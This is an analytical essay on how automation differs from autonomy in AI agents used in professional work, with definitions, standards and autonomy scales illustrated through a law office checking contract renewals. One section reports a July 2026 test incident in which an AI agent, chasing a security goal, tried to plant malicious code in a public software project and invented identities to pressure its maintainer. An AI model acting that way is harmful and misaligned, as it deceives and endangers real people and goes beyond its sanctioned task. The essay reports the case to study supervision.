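# Automation and autonomy in AI-assisted professional work, and what the difference means for supervision

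## What automation and autonomy mean

Automation and autonomy are two ways for a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. An automated system follows steps that people set in advance, and a person supervises it. An autonomous system chooses its own steps toward a user's goal and works without supervision. Under the strict definition, it also learns and changes over time. Engineers and psychologists have long applied this distinction to aircraft, cars and factory equipment. It now also matters to lawyers, doctors and auditors, because their professions expect a responsible person to check the work, and checks that suit an automated system may not suit an autonomous one.

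A law office might need to check 1,000 client contracts for their renewal dates. Many commercial contracts renew automatically unless one side gives notice before a deadline, so a missed date can commit a client to another year of payments.

In the automated version, a programmer writes rules for a program to follow: open each file, search for words such as "renewal" or "expires", and copy the nearest date into a list. A paralegal goes through the list, opens the contracts where the program found no date or several, and passes the result to a lawyer. The program will get some contracts wrong. For example, it finds nothing useful when the term runs for three years from an "effective date" given in a separate schedule. But it fails in the same way each time, so the office can discover many of these failures by running the program on fifty contracts whose dates it already knows.

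In the autonomous version, the office gives an AI agent access to its files and email and tells it to make sure no client misses a renewal, without specifying the steps. The agent decides what to read, whom to write to and when. It might find a reference to an amendment, search the mailbox for it, ask the client for a signed copy, and put a reminder in a lawyer's calendar for June because the notice period is ninety days. The date-extraction program could do none of that. The agent might also write to the wrong company or rely on an amendment that nobody signed, and a paralegal who saw only the final list of dates could not detect either mistake.

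### The definition and its four parts

Design research on voice assistants offers a widely applicable way to distinguish automation from autonomy. Lance Eliot's *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) quotes the distinction from Galdon, Hall and Wang's *Designing Trust in Highly Automated Virtual Assistants*, a chapter published in early 2021. The quoted passage defines automation as a system that performs "a limited set of pre-programmed supervised tasks" for its user, and autonomy as a technology that pursues the user's goals "without supervision" and can learn and change over time. Fernando Galdon's doctoral thesis at the Royal College of Art, *Designing Trust* (2021), gives the same definition almost word for word.

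This definition distinguishes automated from autonomous systems in four separate ways. An automated system follows steps that people give it, works under their supervision, has a limited set of tasks, and stays as its makers left it. An autonomous system has a goal that people give it, works alone, may take on any task that serves the goal, and changes with use.

The date-extraction program counts as automation on every feature. The agent is harder to classify. It has a goal and an open set of tasks, but the office could require a lawyer to approve each letter before it goes out, in which case the agent would choose its own steps under supervision. It changes over time only if it remembers things such as which clients prefer a phone call. Definitions differ in how much weight they give these features, and some remove the distinction between automation and autonomy. The National Academies'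 *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), for example, treats a fully automated task as autonomous.

Whether people supplied steps or a goal matters a great deal to anyone who has to check the work. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) ties this difference to testing. Where people have fixed the rules, they can usually run the system on all its possible inputs, or on a representative set, and so guarantee the output. For an autonomous system, such as a tractor that tills a field while avoiding ditches and fences and keeping people safe, nobody can write a rule for every goal and every situation. Rules limit what such a system may do to reach its goal, but they don't specify how to reach it. Hager and colleagues add that the system must be able to detect when its goal conflicts with those rules, and then fail gracefully. People therefore learn less about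 the agent than about the program from fifty test contracts, because the agent's next letter may depend on how a client answered the last one.

Galdon then writes that autonomous systems "can dynamically set their own goals", which seems to conflict with a definition in which the goals belong to the user. The two are consistent if the system sets only intermediate goals, as when the agent, told to prevent missed renewals, sets out to get the signed amendment. A stronger reading would describe a system that replaces the user's purpose with another, which is more worrying and which the definition does not cover.

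### Alexa, Duplex and Hancock's warning

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and Google Duplex, a system that makes telephone calls, illustrate the contrast. *Designing trust in virtual assistants*, a 2019 draft of the chapter by Galdon, Hall and Wang, compares the two. Alexa handles single requests, such as for the weather, a radio station or an order from Amazon. In a demonstration in May 2018, Duplex booked a hair appointment in an unsupervised call with a woman who did not notice that she was speaking to a machine.

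Galdon and colleagues point to two changes: from single queries to conversation, and from a user who always takes the initiative to a system that may take it. Both affect how users check the system's work. A person who asks Alexa for a radio station hears at once if the wrong one comes on, but a customer who never heard the booking call may not discover a mistake until they arrive at the salon.

The comparison is weak evidence of autonomy. It rests on a company's own demonstration of one very limited task, booking a haircut, and the account doesn't show Duplex learning from one call to the next. The draft's description, "a transition from automation to autonomy", is about right. In the thesis, Galdon prefers to call such assistants "highly automated", partly to avoid suggesting a fully autonomous general intelligence. The draft also mentions an incident in which Alexa recorded a private conversation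 and sent it to other people without its owner's knowledge. Galdon and colleagues present this as a sign of how unpredictable unsupervised agents may become. But Alexa is their example of automation, so the incident equally shows that a simple system can do harm when nobody is watching it.

Peter Hancock is a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), he warned of a growing group of independent systems whose interaction with any human controller was becoming "progressively more diminished and remote". He wanted people to design constraints that favour human beings and impose them on these systems. He also asked practitioners to put users' concerns above technical and financial motives, but he was not hopeful that society would respond.

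*From 'automation' to 'autonomy'* (De Visser, Pak and Shaw, 2018) called Hancock's argument a "stark warning", and Galdon built on that reading. Galdon's 2019 draft softens the warning to a call for attention to the "appropriate design" of highly autonomous systems. In the law office, appropriate design might mean that the agent attaches a reason to every letter it sends, whereas a limit in Hancock's sense could mean that it cannot send letters at all.

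### Why the distinction came into law

Eliot, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, was more concerned with how AI products are sold. In 2020 there was no established scale for grading AI systems that do legal reasoning, and he thought this gap had permitted "misleading and at times outright false assertions by vendors or others". He names no vendor and counts no cases, so it is hard to know how common the practice was. But sellers have a clear incentive to exaggerate. A seller of the date-extraction program could advertise it as an autonomous renewals assistant, and a law firm comparing it with the agent would then see the same description for both products.

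Eliot wanted buyers to be able to compare products. If sellers had to place their products on a common scale (his own has seven levels), a firm would know what it was buying and how to fit it into its practice. Lawyers could judge whether a product would assist them or might eventually replace them, and researchers could measure progress. All the software he saw in law offices at the time was automation: e-discovery tools, which search through documents for a case, and online services that assemble new contracts from old ones.

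Eliot quotes the definition but doesn't settle what autonomy is. He instead adopts a working test, under which an autonomous legal system performs legal reasoning without human aid and as well as a person versed in the law. The second condition adds a requirement of competence that the quoted definition lacks. Suppose the agent handles all 1,000 contracts alone but miscalculates the notice period in eighty of them. Its independence would still count towards autonomy under the quoted definition, but its errors would make it fall short of Eliot's test. His test makes sense for measuring how far the technology has come. The quoted definition is a better guide to supervision because it doesn't exclude agents that act alone and reason badly, which somebody needs to watch.

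### Agents, supervision and accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, uses software tools and acts over several steps towards a goal; "agentic" describes such systems. "Agent" also has an older, broader technical meaning. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "intelligent agent" in AI research as an autonomous entity that observes its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. For the agent in the law office, the files and inboxes it can read serve as its sensors, and the email account and calendar serve as its actuators. The same review notes that even very sophisticated agents often need some human supervision in case of failures or unforeseen situations. The words "without supervision" in the definition are therefore best read as describing what a system can do, not how an office should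 use it.

Supervision is what a responsible person does to direct, check, stop or correct the work of a system or a subordinate. It applies to automation as well as autonomy. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) points out that automation often turns the person who used to do a job into the supervisor of the machine that now does it, and that decades of research have found this monitoring to be a complicated job in itself. The paralegal with the list of dates has become this kind of supervisor.

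Supervision does not necessarily end when a system becomes autonomous. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020), a legal analysis, distinguishes automated functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises while remaining in active control, from a vehicle that makes decisions without the driver's input. The Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg was operating autonomously in this sense, but a safety driver hired by Uber, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and was expected to intervene if necessary. Giving a person the duty to watch an autonomous system does not by itself prevent accidents.

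Accountability means having to explain the work and bear the professional or legal consequences if it is wrong. A person can be accountable for work they did not supervise. A lawyer who never saw the agent's letter to a client may still have to answer for it, an issue that professional rules for lawyers cover in more detail.

Ordinary intuition gives no firm guidance on who should be held responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. Galdon and Wang (2020), in *From Apology to Compensation*, presented 50 people with eight imagined cases in which a virtual assistant acted on its own initiative and caused unintended harm. On average, 48.75 per cent chose no reparation, about 23 per cent wanted some kind of apology and another 23 per cent wanted money. Galdon and Wang interpreted the choice of no reparation as placing responsibility on the user, which they had not expected because the assistant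 had acted on its own initiative. The sample is small, and a person may decline compensation without accepting blame. Professional work also differs from these cases because the user may not be the person harmed. When the agent misses a renewal, the lawyer is the user but the client bears the loss, so holding the user responsible means holding the lawyer responsible.

When these researchers wrote, much of this was still hypothetical. Galdon and colleagues complained in their draft that highly autonomous assistants were too new and too hard to obtain to study properly. They built their survey cases from demonstrations, patents and prototypes. Eliot listed no existing system that could do legal reasoning autonomously, even within a single area of law. In 2025 and 2026, agents entered ordinary offices. A firm could now give an agent a mailbox, a document store and a goal, and questions from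 design research became part of organising the week's work.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from May 2026, brings together evidence that whether greater independence helps or harms depends on how people and systems share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the person still knows what is going on. The review also reports that people tend to regard AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate. Law offices already have habits for supervising subordinates. In a new paralegal's first week, for example, someone checks their letters to clients before they are sent. Before the agent starts on the 1,000 contracts, somebody has to decide which of its letters a lawyer will read before they go out, and who will answer to the client for the rest.

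## The four differences inside the definition

How many of the agent's letters a lawyer should read depends on what the agent decides for itself, which is not clear from the label "autonomous". The definition Eliot quotes combines several properties. For someone checking the work, these raise four questions: who sets the steps, who sets the goal, whether anyone supervises, and whether the system changes with use. The definition also mentions the range of tasks, but that mostly follows from the goal, because a broad goal allows many tasks. The answers to the four questions often go together, but they can vary independently.

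*The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use* (Sartor and Omicini, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which researchers use the word "autonomous". Some call a system autonomous if it can keep working by itself once somebody has started it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, call an agent autonomous to the extent that it can learn to make up for gaps and errors in what it knew at the start. For Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, autonomy depends on whether the system interprets what it perceives in the light of its own internal states or merely reacts. A vendor who has the first sense in mind and a lawyer who has the second could sign a contract for an "autonomous" product while disagreeing about whether it will behave the same way next year.

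### Systems with one feature and not the others

Autonomy means more than running without human intervention. The law office probably already has a script that copies its files to another building at two every morning. A programmer wrote each step and nobody watches it run, but nobody would call it autonomous. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) makes the same point with a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers without human intervention.

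The office's spam filter learns by adjusting the importance it gives to certain words and senders each time someone marks a message as junk. Unlike many AI agents, it therefore changes after installation. But its maker decided that it would sort messages into two piles, and it can do nothing else. Although the people in the office want less junk mail, the filter cannot reduce it by unsubscribing from a mailing list or writing to the sender.

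An AI agent can have the opposite combination, choosing its own steps but learning nothing lasting from them. If the developer stops training the agent's model before release, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds) stay fixed. The agent can still chase a missing amendment, but if it handled the same 1,000 contracts again a month later, with no stored memory of the earlier job, it would start from the same point.

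| System | Who sets the steps? | Who sets the goal? | Does anyone supervise? | Does it change with use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight backup script | A programmer | The office | No | No |
| Date-extraction program | A programmer | The office | Yes, a paralegal checks the list | No |
| Learning spam filter | Its maker | Its maker | Only when a user corrects it | Yes |
| Agent with fixed weights, sending letters by itself | The agent | The office | No | No |
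| The same agent, with a lawyer approving each letter | The agent | The office | Yes | No |

The goal column varies least because people chose the goal in every row. The agent differs from the script mainly in receiving a goal without the steps, though it does set intermediate goals, such as getting the amendment. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes goals of this kind, which an agent completes and sets aside, from "invariant" goals, which must hold the whole time. For example, a self-driving car tries to reach its destination without ever hitting anything. In the office, serving a notice by June is a goal to complete, and never showing one client's contract to another is an invariant. People tend to state the goals to be completed but leave the invariants unstated. A programmer who writes every step can build the invariants in, but an agent that chooses its own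 steps may never be given them.

### What a system can do and what people let it do

The last two rows of the table describe the same software. When a lawyer starts approving the agent's letters, the office's procedure changes but the agent does not. "Without supervision" therefore describes how people use a system as well as what the system is. If the definition of autonomy includes "without supervision", a system stops being autonomous as soon as somebody supervises it. The question of how to supervise autonomous systems, which professional bodies have to answer, then becomes contradictory.

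Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist who builds AI security tools, accepts this consequence in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). He holds that a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto its work at any point, even in a review afterwards. His main example is XBOW, an AI system that looks for security flaws in other companies' software. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous, with no need for human input. But their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of flaws, because of the platform's policy on automated tools.

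This is a fair complaint about advertising. A buyer who believed the advertisement and dismissed its own reviewers would lose a check that the vendor relied on. But the complaint gives an odd result when used to classify software. If HackerOne dropped its policy and the security team stopped reading the reports, XBOW would become more autonomous with no change to its code. Mayoral-Vilches also asks whether a system can adapt to situations that its designers never programmed, which, unlike the question about vetoes, concerns the software itself.

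Using separate names for capacity and permission removes the confusion. Capacity is what the system can do if nobody stops it, and permission is what the responsible people allow it to do. Sifakis draws a similar line when he lists an agent's capabilities and reasoning skills separately from its authority, which covers what it may do and what it may require of others. For example, a broker needs the skill to analyse a deal and also the authority to carry out transactions within set limits. Sifakis places the line slightly differently, though, because he counts a driving licence as a capability, and a licence is at least partly a permission. The term "autonomy" is clearest when it refers only to capacity. People can then ask which steps a system should be allowed to take without approval when it can choose its own.

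A system's permission can be narrower or broader than its capacity. The office can restrict a very capable agent to drafting letters. The office can also let the date-extraction program write its results directly into the lawyers' calendars without anyone checking them, even though the program cannot reliably tell a renewal date from a signature date. That would be unsupervised automation, and across 1,000 contracts it could easily do more damage than a supervised agent.

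### Rival accounts of the capacity

People who agree that autonomy is a capacity still disagree about which capacity it is. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) divides it into five functions, which the office agent can illustrate. Perception turns a scanned contract into usable information. Reflection builds and updates a model of the situation, such as which contracts have amendments. Goal management picks the goals that matter now, so that a notice due on Friday comes before one due in June. Planning works out the steps. Self-adaptation uses learning and reasoning to adjust the agent's behaviour, including how it manages goals and plans. A person or a machine can perform each function, so a system gains autonomy with each one the machine takes over.

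A thermostat is automated but not autonomous on this account. It switches the heater on at one temperature and off at another, its designer could write down everything it will do, and its readings need no interpretation. A chess-playing robot, by contrast, has to work out its moves during the game because nobody can write down a reply to every position.

Sifakis explains the difference with a map of possible situations. The agent controls some of the moves between them, and the environment controls others. The office's agent can send a notice, for example, but it cannot make the client answer an email. A plan marks out a region of the map that no move by the environment leads out of and that does not contain the bad outcome (here, a deadline that passes without notice). Within that region, the agent can reach the target by choosing its own moves well. When the map is finite, an algorithm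 can compute every successful plan before the system starts. When it is infinite or very complex, the system has to plan a limited number of steps ahead while it runs, and nobody can guarantee that a successful plan exists.

Sifakis has given different answers about how many of the five functions an autonomous system needs. In 2018 he wrote that an autonomous agent uses at least one. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) requires a system to perform all five, with little or no intervention from people or other systems. Software that only interprets handwriting might meet the 2018 definition but would certainly fail the 2019 one. An agent with fixed weights is a borderline case under the 2019 definition. It fails if self-adaptation means lasting learning, but it may pass if revising its plans by reasoning is enough.

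Johnson and Verdicchio use a simpler criterion, which is when the course of action is settled. The programmer of the prime-number printer settles everything while writing the code. Their contrasting example is a program that buys shares in the best available company. Its criteria are in the code, but what it buys depends on market data that arrives while it runs. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose and another picks one, perhaps alphabetically or at random. Johnson and Verdicchio call the second version more autonomous. In their view, a system is more autonomous the fewer human decisions it needs while running and the wider its scope of action.

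Roboticists often emphasize nearly the same thing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a subset of automation, distinguished by active decision making. A factory welding robot constantly corrects its own movements, but engineers anticipated the variation and arranged the factory so that the robot would have little to decide. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, associates automation with predefined tasks and very little uncertainty, and autonomy with significant uncertainty.

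The alphabetical tie-break shows a weakness in the run-time criterion. The program identified the tied companies only when it ran, but a designer had already decided how it should handle a tie. The thermostat also waits for data before it acts, so by the same reasoning it has a little autonomy, which Sifakis denies. A better test is whether a person chose the rule that determines the action. A person chose alphabetical order, but nobody chose the agent's email asking a particular client for a signed amendment, or wrote a rule that would produce it.

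*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) uses two axes instead of a single scale. Automation is about who does what, ranging from a machine that suggests options for a person to choose from to one that acts without telling anyone. Technical autonomy is about how independently the machine does its share. A diagnostic program that orders medication without a doctor is more automated than one that only suggests diagnoses. Either program would be more autonomous if it learned from earlier diagnoses and collected data from other systems than if it applied fixed rules to a restricted dataset. A self-driving car can therefore be fully automated and still respond to the same information in the same way every time. The office's backup script is likewise high on automation and low on autonomy.

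Simmler and Frischknecht place a system on the autonomy axis by asking whether an observer can trace how it gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether it can learn from experience, and whether it can widen its inputs, for instance by working with other systems. They turn the answers into numbered levels, which fit current agents poorly. The top level requires a system to be both adaptable and open, and no level covers a system that is open but does not learn, such as the agent with fixed weights, which can search a mailbox and write to strangers. The spam filter gets the second-highest level because it learns. The questions are better for judging how hard a system will be to trace than how much it decides.

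### Two official definitions

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology published in 2022, has a much stricter test for autonomy. It defines an automated system as one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions, while an autonomous system must be capable of changing its "intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. The standard calls systems that operate under outside constraint "heteronomous", and this includes even fully automated systems.

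The standard therefore reverses part of the definition that Eliot quotes. In that definition, supervision was a mark of automation, but under the standard, an automated system can operate without human intervention. The office's agent would count as automated even if it chose its steps freely, as long as it could not change the office's goal or its own domain of use. This makes it hard for a vendor's product to qualify as "autonomous". It also puts the agent in the same broad class as the backup script, so the classification is of little help to the person deciding what to check.

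SAE International, the engineering body behind the best-known scale for self-driving vehicles, decided not to use the word "autonomous" at all. Devitt and colleagues report that SAE objected to the word because it had become a synonym for "automated" and obscured how much a vehicle may depend on communication and cooperation with others. SAE also reasoned that even a car that needs no driver still runs on algorithms and goes where its user tells it to.

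The European Union's AI Act instead defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's recitals explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a self-learning capacity that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a system can meet the definition without being adaptive, as the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm, so the agent with fixed weights is covered. The Act also requires that the system infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the date-extraction program would probably fall outside the definition.

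European lawmakers thus separated independence from change, which the strict definition combines. But their definition determines only whether something counts as an AI system under the Act. A tool that drafts one letter at a lawyer's request and an agent that runs the whole renewals process can both meet it.

### Whether there is a boundary at all

With so many definitions available, some researchers doubt that there is a real distinction between automation and autonomy. Lyons and colleagues write that because machines are deterministic and algorithmic, the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They give the example of a pilot who trusts an autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls but would recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a human wingman, even though both machines make sophisticated decisions on which the pilot's life depends. What people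 understand about a machine also affects how they respond to it. In one experiment Lyons and colleagues cite, participants complied twice as often with a planner's proposal to re-route an unmanned aircraft when they could see the reason for it.

This view has some merit. Johnson and Verdicchio also trace much of a machine's unpredictability to what its users don't know, such as the state of the market or the exact millisecond at which a random-number generator started. A programmer and a paralegal could reasonably disagree about how predictable the office's agent is, but not about whether a lawyer approved the letter of 3 March, because the office can look that up. Lyons and colleagues go on to draw a contrast that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. A designer or operator decides in advance where and when automation will run, and the automation has no authority to decide otherwise.

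Another objection, strongly supported by the debate over autonomous weapons, is that nobody has agreed on a technical boundary. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks whether a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. The British definition required a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". France required a total absence of human supervision and added that such weapons did not yet exist. A government that adopts a demanding definition can therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it is building. At United Nations talks in 2018, the expert group concluded that a general threshold based on technical criteria alone could be difficult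 to define. Autonomy is a spectrum, its meaning shifts as technology advances, and different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it.

That last observation also suggests that supervisors can manage without a threshold by assessing a system's functions one at a time. They rarely need a verdict on the whole system. The office's agent may have no choice of email account but complete freedom over whom it writes to, and a lawyer can check the recipients without worrying about the account. Some cases are also clear even though the boundary is blurred. Of the definitions discussed here, only the bare "no intervention" test, which Johnson and Verdicchio reject, would make the backup script autonomous.

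Some philosophers make the more basic objection that no machine is autonomous. Spiegel (2024) sets out this argument in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* and attributes it to Julian Nida-Rümelin and Markus Gabriel, among others. "Autonomy" contains the Greek word for law, and strictly speaking an autonomous being prescribes the rules that govern its own actions. A machine is an automaton, which somebody else has programmed to move as it does. On this view, engineers who call machines autonomous blur an important difference.

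Spiegel answers that learning algorithms are more independent of their programmers than a coffee machine is, so the boundary must be fluid. This doesn't quite answer the philosophers' complaint, which is about a difference in kind, and a very independent machine might still be of the wrong kind. It seems better to concede the point but deny that it matters here. Simmler and Frischknecht do this when they note that the technical use of "autonomy" is far less demanding than Kant's. Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety*, add that trouble starts when people forget the difference and imagine a machine with free will and interests of its own. The office's agent needs neither free will nor interests to send a letter that no lawyer would have sent. The point does matter to the office in one way, because a system that is not a responsible person cannot take over the lawyer's responsibility.

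### Freedom over means

A test in July 2026 showed how far a system can go in choosing its own means to a goal that people set. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, staff gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. They deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

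Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it took these steps to complete its task. Nobody had told it not to deceive anyone either, because AISI's staff had not until then thought such instructions clearly necessary. The agent therefore had an explicit goal to complete but no invariant ruling out deception. AISI also warns that the conditions were unusual and that it cannot be sure whether the agent believed the situation was real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a further report that AISI published in October 2026, examines why the model pursued the attack.

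The case is awkward for several of the definitions. Learning does not explain what the agent did, and the agent kept the goal that people gave it. Under ISO/IEC 22989, one would have to argue that the agent changed its domain of use when it left the simulated network for a real project. The case also tests a reassurance from Johnson and Verdicchio, who argued that a machine can act only through the equipment and instructions that people give it, so anyone who imagines a murderous chess robot should ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" The equivalent of the knife here is the internet connection, which AISI's staff provided. But a connection that lets an agent download a tool can also let it open accounts and write to strangers, so it limits the agent much less than a mechanical arm limits a robot.

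For supervision, the most useful test is to ask which choices the system makes that no person has made or approved. A person makes a choice in advance by writing a rule that fixes what the system will do, as the designer of the alphabetical tie-break did. A person approves a choice by seeing the particular step and agreeing to it. Giving a system a goal and the means to act doesn't make or approve the choices it then makes. AISI's staff, for example, allowed internet access, but nobody there approved a false identity.

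Systems that would share a single label get different answers to this question. The backup script and the date-extraction program make no such choices, although the date-extraction program can apply its programmer's choices to contracts they don't fit. The agent that sends letters by itself makes a great many. It makes fewer when a lawyer approves each letter, but it still chooses which files to open and which clients need no letter. The lawyer sees only the letters it drafts, not its decisions to leave a client out.

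## Scales that grade a system's autonomy

A lawyer could read every letter before an AI agent sends it, or read none of them. A law office might also choose something in between, such as holding back only the letters to new clients or giving the lawyer an hour to stop each one. A level of autonomy is a grade on a scale that runs from full human performance to full system performance, and researchers have drawn up many scales to name the arrangements in the middle. Some grade how much say a person keeps, while others grade what the system can do well by itself, so the same agent can have a high level on one scale and a modest level on another.

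### Ten levels from undersea vehicles

One of the most influential lists came from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms from a distance, for instance to search for objects and recover them. Eliot reproduces the ten levels but credits them to a later paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Slightly reworded, they are:

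1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
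9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The change from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for the office's letters. At level 5, a letter stays in the drafts folder until a lawyer approves it. At level 6, it goes out at five o'clock unless the lawyer stops it, so all the letters go out if the lawyer spends the afternoon in court.

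Levels 7, 8 and 9 describe the same action and differ only in what the person learns about it. The list therefore grades how much control the person has over a decision up to level 6, and how much they are told about it after that. An office might want a combination that the list doesn't offer, such as an agent that waits for approval and also reports every file it opened.

The list also treats a job as one decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. The office's agent might acquire information at level 8, opening contracts without mentioning them unless somebody asks, and send letters at level 5. Rating the agent at level 5 overall would hide the fact that nobody checks its analysis, in which it might rely on an unsigned amendment.

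Researchers disagree about how much such levels can predict. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Kaber, a human-factors researcher cited by Galdon and colleagues, regards the level of automation as a basic design choice that determines how well operators can oversee a system. Jamieson and Skraaning replied to Kaber that human-factors models had been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. They agree with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence, so the dispute is mainly about whether levels still help designers. Findings from process control may not apply to a law office, but it would still be unwise to assume that moving from level 7 to level 5 will reduce errors there by any particular amount.

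### Driving levels and operating conditions

The best-known scale today grades driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines six levels by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to events, and who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over? | Where does it work? |
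|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Defined conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Defined conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Defined conditions |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Defined conditions |
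| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could drive |

Drivers no longer have to supervise constantly once a system reaches Level 3. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road because the system cannot recognise some events. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over, and the system must give them enough warning to respond. At Level 4 the person can sleep, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. The office's agent might resemble a Level 3 system if it hands over any contract it cannot interpret. But if it hands one over at five o'clock on the last day of a notice period, the lawyer won't have time to take over as required.

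The last column of the table covers the operating conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as roads, weather and speeds. SAE International calls these the operational design domain. The standard treats them as separate from the division of roles and combines the two only for simplicity. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description therefore needs both the level and the conditions, except at Levels 0 and 5.

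The office could also define operating conditions for its agent, such as contracts in English whose amendments are all on file. Driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 also have to detect when they are about to leave their operating conditions. To do the same, the agent would have to detect that an amendment was missing and stop, which is harder than detecting the end of a motorway.

Manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed a system to do. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the role of taking over, and a Level 4 system in a test car remains Level 4 when a test driver has to supervise it. If Uber designed the system that killed Elaine Herzberg to work eventually without a driver, its level would have been high, but it would not have described the job of Rafaela Vasquez, who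 was supposed to be watching the road that day.

The numbers are also easy to misread as scores. SAE International treats them as names for categories, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2 and fractions such as 2.5 have no meaning. Someone who worked on the 2021 revision told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there was no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", but conceded that the levels were a convention and could have been different. One car can have features at several levels, such as cruise control at Level 1 and automated valet parking at Level 4, so the level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

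An engineer explained in SAE Update (2022) that J3016 has discouraged the word "autonomous" since its first edition in 2014. One reason is that even the most advanced car operates under its user's commands and may depend on outside help. Another is that people had stopped using the word consistently. Some reserved it for Level 5, others applied it to every level, and some American states wrote laws that used it for roughly Level 3 and above. SAE International also advises against "automated vehicle", because the system automates the driving, not the vehicle. The same advice would suit a law office, which could ask what level an agent has when it sends a notice instead of what level the product has.

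### Eliot's seven levels for legal reasoning

Eliot adapted the driving scale to law, as others had already done for surgical robots. At Level 0, lawyers work by hand and mostly on paper. Level 1 covers simple tools such as word processors and spreadsheets, and Level 2 covers more advanced ones, such as software that predicts case outcomes. Level 3 is "semi-autonomous". Automation becomes autonomy at Level 4, where a system reasons by itself within a limited area of law, such as bankruptcy. A Level 5 system does this across all of law. Level 6 is for systems that surpass human ability, and Eliot included it as a placeholder without predicting that anyone would build one.

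Eliot knew that Level 3 was controversial. Critics of such categories argue that a system is either autonomous or not, and that a middle level is vague and invites misuse. Eliot accepted that risk, but he thought that some AI clearly goes beyond ordinary automation without being autonomous, and that a complete scale needs a level for it.

The critics' worry is serious because Eliot wanted his scale to stop vendors exaggerating. He offers no precise test for separating Level 2 from Level 3, only a "reasonableness test", and suggests that a standards body might one day rate products. His examples don't help much. They put machine learning that predicts cases at Level 2 and machine learning that performs legal reasoning at Level 3, although he had argued earlier against discussing autonomy in terms of particular techniques. The seller of the date-extraction program could add some machine learning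 and claim Level 3.

But removing the middle level would probably make exaggeration worse. An agent that handles most renewals well but needs a lawyer for the unusual ones would have to count as either advanced assistance or autonomous, and its seller would very likely call it autonomous. Eliot was right to keep a middle level, but he should have defined it by what the person still has to do, as J3016 does.

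Level 4 has a similar problem. Eliot borrowed the idea of operating conditions from driving, but lawyers have no agreed way to divide the law into areas. He lists more than twenty areas, from animal law to tax law, and then offers an alternative division by type of work, such as contracts or legal research. He also admits that someone could choose a subdivision so narrow that autonomy within it would be trivial. Finding renewal dates in one client's standard lease might be an example.

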